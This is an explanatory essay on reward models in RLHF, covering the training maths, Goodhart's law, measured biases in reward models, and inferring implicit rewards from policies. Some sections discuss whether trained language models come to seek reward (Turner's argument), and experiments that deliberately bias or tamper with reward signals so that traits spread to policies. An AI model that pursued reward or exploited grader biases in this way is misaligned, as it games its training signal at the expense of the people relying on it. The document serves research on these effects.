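# Reward models as measurements of a model's dispositions and as training targets

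## What a reward model is, and the two uses of its score

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good the response is. Developers train it on judgments by people (or by other AI systems) and then use it to train a second model, called the policy, which gives each possible response to a prompt some probability. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a standard way to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant.

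A reward model's score has two uses. Researchers can use it to train a policy, updating the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. They can also use it as a diagnostic, to learn how a policy behaves without changing its weights. The two uses interfere with each other because training that raises the score can also change what a high score means.

### From comparisons to a score

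Reward models exist because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Some tasks have a checkable result, such as a sum or a program that must pass a test, but many do not. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot. No fact settles which is better, but most readers can pick one, and picking is far easier than writing a better poem. Developers therefore collect people's choices as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. They use a proxy because, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, we cannot model human preferences precisely enough to optimise them directly.

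*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. The model then generates two responses to a prompt $x$, and a labeller marks one as preferred, $y_w$, and the other as rejected, $y_l$. Some labelling interfaces also record the strength of the preference, but most developers keep only which response was preferred.

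A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns these choices into scores. It assumes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the gap between two scores fixes how often a labeller prefers one response to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, labellers choose each one half the time. If one response scores 1 point higher, they choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%.

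The reward model itself is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its weights to make the Bradley-Terry loss small, averaged over all the comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss on a pair is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred response 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. Each training step therefore raises the scores of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, most strongly for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

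The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 points to the score of every response to one prompt changes none of the predicted choices, a point Rafailov and colleagues make more generally. So a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is not, by itself, evidence that the policy did better on the first. This matters little for training, which compares responses to the same prompt, but it can mislead anyone who treats raw scores as measurements.

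The single number also mixes many qualities. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the annotator's culture and the interface they used. People's choices also do not always fit on one scale. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences.

### Training the policy

Once the reward model is fixed, developers train the policy $\pi$ to maximise

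$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses, over prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The second, the KL penalty, discourages the policy from moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model from which training started. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy concentrates on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The positive number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty per unit of divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar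 to its training data, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The best policy's probability for each response is proportional to the reference policy's probability times a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Dividing these products by $Z(x)$, their sum over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

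Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The reference policy gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 2. With $\beta = 1$, B's weight is $0.1 \times e^2 \approx 0.74$ and A's is 0.9, so the optimal policy gives B about 45% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ it gives B about 86% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ almost always. A response that the reference policy never gives still has probability zero under the optimal policy, however high its score.

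Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for real text, because it sums over every possible response, so developers approach the optimum by reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates the policy's weights. Rafailov and colleagues' method skips the separate reward model. It solves the equation above for $r$ and fits the policy directly to the comparisons.

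### The same score as measurement and as target

Suppose a teacher wants to know how much of a 2,000-word list a pupil can spell, and tests 20 words drawn at random. A pupil who can spell 60% of the list will get about 12 right, so the teacher can estimate the 60% from the score. If the teacher then drills those 20 words until the pupil gets them all right, the score rises from 12 to 20, but the number of words on the list the pupil can spell rises only from about 1,200 to about 1,208. The test and the marking are the same, but the teacher has used the score to guide the teaching, so it no longer gives a good estimate of how much of the list the pupil can spell.

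Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is a rule of thumb: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. If the teacher had responded to the 12 by teaching spelling rules, the score and the knowledge might still have risen together. Similarly, RLHF often makes models more useful. How far a score diverges from what it is meant to measure depends on how strongly the score is optimised and where its errors lie.

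Diagnostic use of a reward model might mean sampling a thousand answers from a frozen policy, scoring them, and comparing their average score with another policy's on the same prompts. Training use feeds the same scores into the weight updates. In practice, training use has dominated. Lambert complained in *Why reward models are key for alignment* (2024) that developers treated reward models as intermediate artefacts of training and ignored what they could reveal. Researchers can write two texts that differ only in, say, political viewpoint and see which one the reward model scores higher, without prompting a chatbot for its opinion.

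The essay includes a small probe of this kind, using a publicly available reward model. The fragment "I love to" scored 2.17. Adding "walk" lowered the score to −0.39, and then adding "the dog" raised it to 2.31. An auditor might look into these jumps out of curiosity, but in a training run that scored unfinished text, they would be part of the signal that shapes the policy.

### Dispositions, outputs and capabilities

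A diagnostic measurement should reveal a disposition, which is a stable tendency to behave a certain way under certain conditions, including conditions nobody has tested yet. The simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) is that an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M were C to obtain. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it.

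The standard counterexamples also apply to language models. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material would not break when struck, because the packing masks the disposition. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break when struck if someone nearby hated the sound and tore the dish apart. Similarly, a filter that blocks insults can hide a model's tendency to produce them, and an instruction to play a rude character can draw insults from a model that otherwise gives none. Philosophers disagree about whether the wrapped glass is still disposed to break or only disposed to break when unwrapped. When measuring a model's dispositions, it is sensible to state all the conditions, including filters and instructions.

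A single output is therefore weak evidence of a disposition. A researcher may happen to see a response that the policy gives only once in a thousand tries. A larger sample reduces this risk, but it doesn't show how the policy behaves under conditions that weren't sampled. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that different dispositions can produce the same outputs under the sampled conditions. For example, one policy might always admit its mistakes and another only when the user could check, and a test made up of checkable questions would not distinguish them.

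A disposition also differs from a capability. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) informally describe capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. A model may be able to write a convincing lie but almost never write one. Test theory usually models the chance of success on a task as $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\theta$ is ability, $b$ is difficulty and $a$ is how sharply the task distinguishes higher from lower ability. In this model, more ability never lowers the chance of success. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue that this curve is wrong for propensities, where too much and too little can both cause failure. They replace it with the product of a rising and a falling logistic curve, which peaks in between. Their example is a choice between $10 for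 certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, $15, but a reckless system gambles on the $500 and an overcautious one takes the $10.

### What the score favours, what the policy does and what it pursues

Readers of reward scores can easily confuse three separate facts about a trained system: which responses the reward model scores highly, which responses the policy tends to give, and what outcome, if any, the policy pursues.

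In the two-answer example, the reward model scored B 2 points higher than A, but with $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy still gave A more often because the reference policy favoured A so strongly. Real training adds further differences between scores and behaviour, because it stops short of the optimum and covers only some prompts. The reward model's scores therefore show which way training pushes the policy, but not how the trained policy behaves.

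A policy trained to get reward also need not have reward as its goal. The formula for the optimal policy specifies probabilities but not the computation that produces them. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) argued that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" by strengthening whatever computations led to it, and that it need not become the agent's goal.

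Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. When the robot does this, its network is processing information about rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the updates strengthen routines such as grabbing rubbish when it comes into view. Even if the robot later comes to understand the button and its effects, its training has not strengthened a drive to press it, and pressing it might change the robot until it no longer cleared rubbish. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably picks reward without the task over the task without reward, which this robot would not do.

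Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects equally for everything that accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours agents that seek reward, agents that seek the goal and agents that seek red objects alike. Similarly, evolution selected organisms for genetic fitness, but humans mostly care about other things.

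I think the reply refutes the inference but not its conclusion, because we can't tell from a high score in training whether a policy pursues reward.

In a note added in September 2023, Turner limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly from sampled rewards. The argument does not cover a system that plans ahead by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward. At the time of the original essay, Turner had also not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model. This matters for language models because a pretrained model has already been trained on a great deal of text about reward, and Turner allows that if thoughts about reward are present when reward arrives, training can strengthen them. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a given language model is reward-seeking,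 meaning that it acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards.

### Reliability and predictive validity

Two standards from psychological testing apply to any attempt to measure a disposition. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and it has predictive validity if the result predicts how the system will behave elsewhere. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* that high reliability is necessary but not sufficient for high validity.

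*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that the correlation between a measure and an outcome cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. For example, a test with a reliability of 0.40 can correlate at most 0.63 with an outcome, even if the outcome is recorded perfectly.

A frozen reward model gives the same text the same score every time, apart from rounding, and the average score over a large sample of answers barely changes from one run to the next. This reliability is not enough to show that the average predicts behaviour on a different set of prompts.

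In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave each of 25 models a 300-item questionnaire 30 times. The items covered typical chatbot habits, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers. The answers formed five scales with internal consistency of at least 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Contreras also had people rate the models' responses to ordinary requests. The average correlation between the models' self-reports and the raters' judgments was 0.09. The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 or more, so noise in them cannot explain a figure that low. On caution, the trait that raters judged most consistently, the correlation was slightly negative. Only wordiness showed a moderate correlation, at 0.40, and that estimate was uncertain.

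A model's answers can also be consistent for reasons unrelated to the trait being measured. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a personality inventory that includes opposed items such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious respondent agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while a respondent who favours high numbers agrees with both. Humans who scored high on one kind of item tended to score low on the other, but models that scored high on one tended to score high on both. The researchers attributed 81–90% of the variation between models to this kind of response bias, compared with 9–16% among people. Choice tasks are open to the same bias, since a model may favour the option labelled B whatever it offers. Across 29 instruments, including choices between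 lotteries, they found that an instrument's apparent reliability depended almost entirely on the share of its items for which the trait and the bias lead to opposite answers.

Some other tests have found tendencies in language models that do carry over from one setting to another. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to shift six families of models along scales such as risk aversion, and found that estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that most of the models tested kept their relative appetite for risk across three differently structured settings. Researchers still have to demonstrate this carry-over for each measure, including a reward score.

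## What a reward model's scores say about the policy trained on it

Researchers can look for patterns in a reward model's scores, such as a tendency to score long answers highly, before they train a policy on it. This takes little compute, because scoring a text requires a single pass through the network. Predicting how much of such a pattern will appear in a policy trained on the scores is harder. Two experiments published in 2026 had very different results.

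### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary small enough to test in full. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten openly available reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That meant about 128,000 answers for reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 language models and about 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma. The scores are comparable because all the answers respond to the same prompt, and scoring every token is certain to find the highest and lowest.

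In the smallest of the ten, variants of "love" took five of the top six places, and "felicity" took the other. Near the bottom, "murderers" and "Hitler" ranked close to "pathologist". The researchers also found systematically low scores for names for groups of people, including "Jews", "Black people" and "homosexuals". They suggest that training against harmful text may be the cause. If many of the rejected responses in the training data abuse a group, a reward model could learn to give low scores to the group's name as well as to the abuse.

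Some of what the search found had little to do with values. Common tokens scored too high. Scores also separated positive words more finely than negative ones when the question was about the greatest thing, and negative words more finely when it was about the worst. An auditor who asks only one version of a question could mistake this framing effect for a preference.

The researchers also looked at which tokens fine-tuned chatbots were most likely to produce. The lists were full of words like "The" and "A", which often start sentences. A reward model scores a text as a finished answer, so its list is easier to interpret. However, a full search is feasible only for very short answers. For longer ones, the researchers used an algorithm that swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. It found similar patterns but is not guaranteed to find the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

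### Regressing scores on labelled features

Ordinary responses run to hundreds of words, and for these researchers can label the features of each text and estimate how many points each feature is worth. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, fitted the regression

$$r(t_i) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t_i(\tau) + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $t_i(\tau)$ is 1 if text $t_i$ has feature $\tau$ and 0 if not. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$, which they call the feature imprint, is the number of points the feature adds when the other features stay the same. (It has nothing to do with the $\beta$ of the KL penalty.) The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs whatever is common to all responses to one prompt, including the arbitrary constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves in the scores.

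The team applied this to a public dataset of 160,800 pairs of responses, which labellers had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text for 19 features. The team then compared a reward model before and after training on this dataset. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, so training turned a penalty for harmless text into a bonus. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 but stayed positive, although the dataset was not meant to teach eloquence.

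In 26% of pairs, even the trained reward model gave the higher score to the response the human had rejected. Some of these disagreements probably come from doubtful labels. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with it both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with it both times.

A regression can find only the features that someone thought to list. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead trains a language model to explain a reward model's scores in open-ended text, using the reward model's own behaviour to favour explanations that hold up. The paper then uses the suspected biases to build pairs of texts for retraining the reward model. Known biases have also proved hard to remove. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found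 that scores still depended on length, flattery of the user and overconfidence, despite earlier work on all three. They also found a bias towards the styles of particular language models, which makes it harder to compare two policies by their average scores, because one could score higher on style alone.

### Biases inherited from the base model

Labellers' tastes explain only some of these patterns. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) showed that a reward model also inherits leanings from the language model it started as. The earlier token search had included two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. When they scored answers about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based one gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom".

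To measure the difference, the 2026 team wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They looked at how ten leading reward models ranked 263 words that experts had sorted into two classes. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern a person's own goals. Communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. On the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. On the negative questions, the pattern reversed. A reward model that gave certain words a high score whatever the question would not produce this reversal.

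The effect was of medium size, with a Cohen's $d$ of 0.40 to 0.43. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread around them. When two bell curves are 0.4 apart on this scale, a random draw from the higher one is larger than a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time. The preference is also relative, because both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens. Llama-based reward models had on average 2.33 agency words and 3.67 communion words, while Gemma-based ones had no agency words and 5 communion words.

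The ten reward models came from several developers and differed in more than their base, so the team also trained their own from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap was widest at the start of training, narrowed, and levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. The team also trained on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. The gap was smaller with more data, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate it.

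That threshold may not carry over to other cases. When the team added reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap between them and the other two did not close even after 100,000 pairs. Two publicly available reward models also differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their developers had used a training method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, and it may have preserved the base model's leanings too. The agency and communion split was already present in the base models' word probabilities, and in the implicit reward computed from the ratio between them.

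A reward model used to measure other models has biases of its own, which can come from its base model. Suppose an auditor scores two chatbots' answers to questions about how to live, and one chatbot talks more about friendship while the other talks more about achievement. A Gemma-based reward model might score the first higher, and a Llama-based one the second. To learn about the chatbots themselves, the auditor would have to compare several reward models with different bases and discount any result that changes with the base.

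### How much of a bias reaches the policy

Christian and colleagues expect the differences they found to show up in chatbots, but their evidence comes from scores and word probabilities, not from policies trained on the reward models. Two other teams trained policies and measured a known bias in both the reward model and the policy.

In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) wanted to help outsiders detect whether a company had trained on users' private documents. They biased reward models to give higher scores to responses that included a distinctive string of characters, but only when a document contained a certain marker. They trained 100 policies on each of two tasks, answering questions about documents and summarising meetings. Half of the policies were trained with the documents and half without them. The team then tested all of them on documents that had not been used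 in training.

On the question-answering task, the marker raised the reward model's score for a response with the string by 0.48 points. In the trained policies, it raised the string's log probability by only 0.08, which makes the string about 8% more likely. On the summarising task, the figures were 0.53 and 0.12. The policies' shift was about 17% of the reward model's bias on question answering and 23% on summarising, and the researchers describe reinforcement learning as a lossy channel. The trace was also uneven, and a test that wrongly flagged 10% of the policies trained without documents caught 67% of the question-answering policies trained with them.

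These percentages are easy to misread because they divide a change in log-probability by a number of reward points. Doubling every score would halve the percentage without changing the reward model's rankings. The researchers present the ratio as an empirical observation and don't yet offer a theory to explain it.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, got the opposite result. Their starting policy used the keyword "AI" in 19.4% of its responses, and those responses tended to be better than the rest. GPT-4.1 ranked the policy's responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. After PPO training on that reward model, the policy used the keyword in every response to the test prompts.

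Given pairs of responses that differed in little besides the keyword, GPT-4.1, the judge, preferred the one without it 79.4% of the time. But in 41% of the training pairs only the preferred response contained the keyword, and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. Such pairs don't show a reward model that the responses were preferred for their quality rather than for the keyword. On 1,000 new pairs with similar content, the reward model gave responses with the keyword an average of 5.84 points and responses without it 5.23. A survey of 20 people produced a similar imbalance in the preferences, so the effect does not depend on an AI judge.

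The keyword became more common even without a biased reward model. The team used four public reward models for best-of-N sampling, where the policy generates N responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. On matched pairs, these reward models gave slightly lower scores to responses with the keyword. Best-of-N sampling changes no weights. As N grew, the selected responses contained the keyword more often, because the policy's better responses were the ones that had it. When the researchers built policies whose responses with the keyword were only slightly better, the keyword rate still rose from 11.0% to 33.2% at N = 16. It did not rise when responses with and without the keyword were about equally good.

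They also ran the reverse test, using biased reward models to train ordinary policies, in which the keyword had no link to quality. The keyword rate rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one run and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. So a bias in the reward model alone can reach the policy, but in these runs the effect was much smaller than when the policy's own responses linked the keyword to quality. The researchers created that link deliberately and say it is an open question whether it arises in standard training.

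### What the size of the penalty does

The formula for the optimal policy shows how a fixed gap in scores can have a small effect or a huge one. Divide the optimal probability of a response with some feature by that of a response without it, and the sum $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi_r(\text{with})}{\pi_r(\text{without})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{with})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{without})}\; e^{\Delta r/\beta}.$$

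Training multiplies the odds of the feature by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap in score and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. For example, scores of 5.84 and 5.23 differ by 0.61 points, and a feature that starts out in 20% of responses has odds of 0.25.

| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Share of responses with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.84 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 3.39 | 46% |
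| 0.25 | 11.5 | 74% |
| 0.1 | 446 | 99% |

The table is an illustration and does not reproduce either study. It assumes that the feature always adds exactly 0.61 points and that training reaches the optimum. Hahm and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001. The formula then predicts a rate of nearly 100%, in line with what they saw. Chen and colleagues used 0.01 for one training algorithm and 0.04 for the other. By the formula, a gap of 0.48 at $\beta = 0.04$ should multiply the odds by about 160,000, but the string became only 8% more likely. A KL penalty this small can hardly account for the weak transmission, though Chen and colleagues call the result consistent with one. It is more likely that the policies stopped far short of the optimum, since training made only one pass over the data.

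The same formula also indicates which gap in scores matters. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's responses to a prompt that have a feature. As the penalty weakens, the optimal $p$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{d(1/\beta)} = p\,(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\big),$$

where the two averages are over the policy's own responses with and without the feature. A matched pair of texts isolates what the feature itself is worth to the reward model. The policy moves according to the average gap between the responses it really gives, which includes everything that happens to accompany the feature. This is why the four public reward models could pass a matched-pair test and still make the keyword more common. An auditor who wants to predict the effect of training should therefore score a sample of the starting policy's responses as well as matched pairs.

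Rarity also matters because of the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.16 at a starting rate of 20% and about one millionth at a starting rate of one in a million. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for training that has not reached the optimum. In a simplified model of policy-gradient training, each response contributes to the update in proportion to its current probability. If a reward model is wrong only about responses that the starting policy almost never gives, the trained policy stays close to the one that correct scores would have produced, at least for a limited training time. This may partly explain why the distinctive string, which a policy would rarely write unprompted, spread so much less than a common word like "AI".

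Both experiments used small models and artificial biases. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, April 2026) describes a case from a commercial product. After the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. OpenAI compared the scores its reward signals gave to outputs with and without creature words on the same tasks. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

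Here, examining the reward signal directly identified the cause, but only after people had noticed the habit. The scores would not have shown how far the habit would spread. OpenAI applied the signal only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, yet creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without that personality. The company thinks that some of its models' outputs, including some that mentioned goblins, then went into the training data for later models. GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality, used the words more than GPT-5.4.

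One such case doesn't show how much bias usually reaches the policy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces how a systematic shift in labellers' judgments could pass through the reward model and change the policy's odds of producing particular responses, but notes that no one has measured the size of this effect in real systems.

### Accuracy and the quality of the policy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the preferred response higher. Whether a more accurate reward model produces a better policy depends on how the developers use its scores.

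*RewardBench 2* (2025), a widely used accuracy benchmark, reports tests of both uses. In best-of-16 sampling with 113 reward models, accuracy on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with average performance on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The researchers then used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to policies that averaged near 60. Some of the most accurate reward models, which came from a different base model than the policy, barely helped.

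In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues made ten reward models of varying accuracy by flipping some of the training labels. Accuracy was only weakly related to how well the resulting policies performed, and reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. *R-Align* (2026) compares two language models that acted as judges and had similar accuracy on standard benchmarks. Reward rose steadily during training under both judges, but the policy trained with one kept improving on outside tests while the policy trained with the other collapsed.

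Part of the explanation is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often, and one reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.50 while another scores them 1 and 0. Both are perfectly accurate, but the first produces a training signal a hundred times weaker. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward model's scores vary little across the responses a policy is likely to give, training must be slow, however accurate the scores are. The minimum time to reach a given improvement scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes that minimum ten times longer. Developers can rescale the scores, but this does not help if the reward model separates good answers from bad ones only among answers the policy rarely gives. So when two policies are trained on the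 same reward model, one can improve quickly and the other hardly at all.

Some reward model mistakes also do more harm than others, and some even help. Shang and colleagues simulated a policy choosing among one excellent answer worth 1 point, one mediocre answer worth 0.8 and several bad ones worth −1. If the policy starts out much more likely to give the mediocre answer than the excellent one, correct scores push it towards the mediocre answer, where it can stall for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, the policy moves straight to the excellent one. Best-of-N sampling doesn't stall this way because it only ranks answers that the policy has already generated, which may help explain why accuracy predicts its results so much better.

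The same team tried to build a better predictor by ignoring mistakes that are harmless according to their theory. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually did better than plain accuracy, but its correlation with policy improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. These figures depend on "correct" scores that came from another reward model, as in the experiments of Wen and colleagues. Shang's team saw similar trends when a GPT model judged the policies instead.

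A reward model's accuracy can still help predict how well the policy will perform if the test resembles the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compares two multilingual benchmarks across 17 reward models, each used to train the same starting policy. Accuracy on a general benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' performance, while accuracy on a new benchmark for cultural awareness explained more than 60%. Wen and colleagues likewise found that accuracy predicted less when the test prompts differed from those used to evaluate the policy.

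*RewardBench 2* advises against simply downloading the top reward model on the leaderboard, and recommends using its training recipe on a base model that matches the policy. Its results support this for training, but the approach has a drawback for measurement, because a policy and a reward model with the same base are likely to share leanings. If both lean towards communion words, the reference policy and the score both raise the odds that the optimal policy uses them, and the same reward model will then rate the result highly. A reward model with a different base may be less effective for training that policy but more useful for checking it.

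## Inferring a reward function from a trained model's behaviour

An auditor who has access to a trained policy but not its reward model can work backwards from the policy's behaviour to a reward function that would have produced it. If the policy is exactly optimal for a known training objective, the inference takes one line of algebra. But real policies fall short of the optimum, and quite different reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

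### The implicit reward

Taking logarithms in the formula for the optimal policy and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term, the implicit reward, is positive for responses that the trained policy gives more often than the reference policy does, and negative for those it gives less often. The second term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when an auditor compares two responses to the same prompt.

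In the earlier two-answer example, the reference policy gave A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and training with $\beta = 1$ raised B to about 0.45. The implicit reward is $\log(0.451/0.1) \approx 1.51$ for B and $\log(0.549/0.9) \approx -0.49$ for A. These differ by 2 points, as the original scores did. The auditor can't recover the original scores of 0 and 2, since scores of 5 and 7 would have produced the same policy.

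The auditor also needs to know $\beta$, because a gap of 2 points with $\beta = 1$ leads to the same policy as a gap of 0.2 points with $\beta = 0.1$. Without $\beta$, the auditor can use the probabilities to work out the order of the rewards and the relative sizes of the gaps, but not the size of each gap in points.

The same algebra works for any two models, even if neither was trained from the other, as long as the first gives some probability to everything the second can write. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) show in *From r to Q* that every language model is the exact optimum for some reward function over individual tokens, though that function "may not be smooth or well-behaved". Even a model that picked tokens at random would have one. So the existence of a reward function that fits a model is no evidence that anyone trained the model on it, or that the model pursues it.

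### Very unlikely tokens

The raw log ratio is misleading for responses that neither model would give. Suppose a meaningless token has a probability of one in a trillion under one model and one in a billion under another. Its log ratio is 6.9. If the probability of "Love" falls from 0.8 to 0.4, its log ratio is only −0.69. A ranking by implicit reward would put the meaningless token near the top, although users would almost never see it.

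Christian and colleagues therefore weight each token's log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p),$$

where $p$ is the token's probability under the first model and $q$ its probability under the second. With this mixture weighting, the meaningless token scores about three billionths and "Love" scores −0.42.

To check the formula, the team fine-tuned a small Gemma model to answer questions about the best thing in the world with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". When they compared the model before and after fine-tuning on nine held-out questions, the mixture-weighted score ranked those ten words highest. Some other formulas did equally well, but the team preferred mixture weighting partly because swapping the two models only reverses the ranking and flips the signs.

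They then asked which reward would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B, again using the question about the greatest thing ever. Of 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score, 0.50. "Love" scored −0.39, lower than every other token except a formatting marker for bold text. They repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every pair, and the gap tended to grow with model size. They had found the same split in reward models built on the two families.

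The formatting marker's place at the bottom shows that the method picks up every difference in behaviour, including those unrelated to values. The weighting also makes large changes in rare responses easy to miss. If training raised the probability of a dangerous answer from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the raw log ratio would be 13.8, but the weighted score would be only 0.007. An auditor looking for rare failures would need to compute the raw ratio on a list of responses chosen in advance.

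### Sensitivity to wording

An implicit reward can also serve as a reward model. Developers can fit the log ratio to people's comparisons, as direct preference optimisation (DPO) does, and then use it to score new responses. Earlier research had found that these implicit reward models rank unfamiliar responses less accurately than ordinary reward models do. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by building both kinds from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same preference data and loss.

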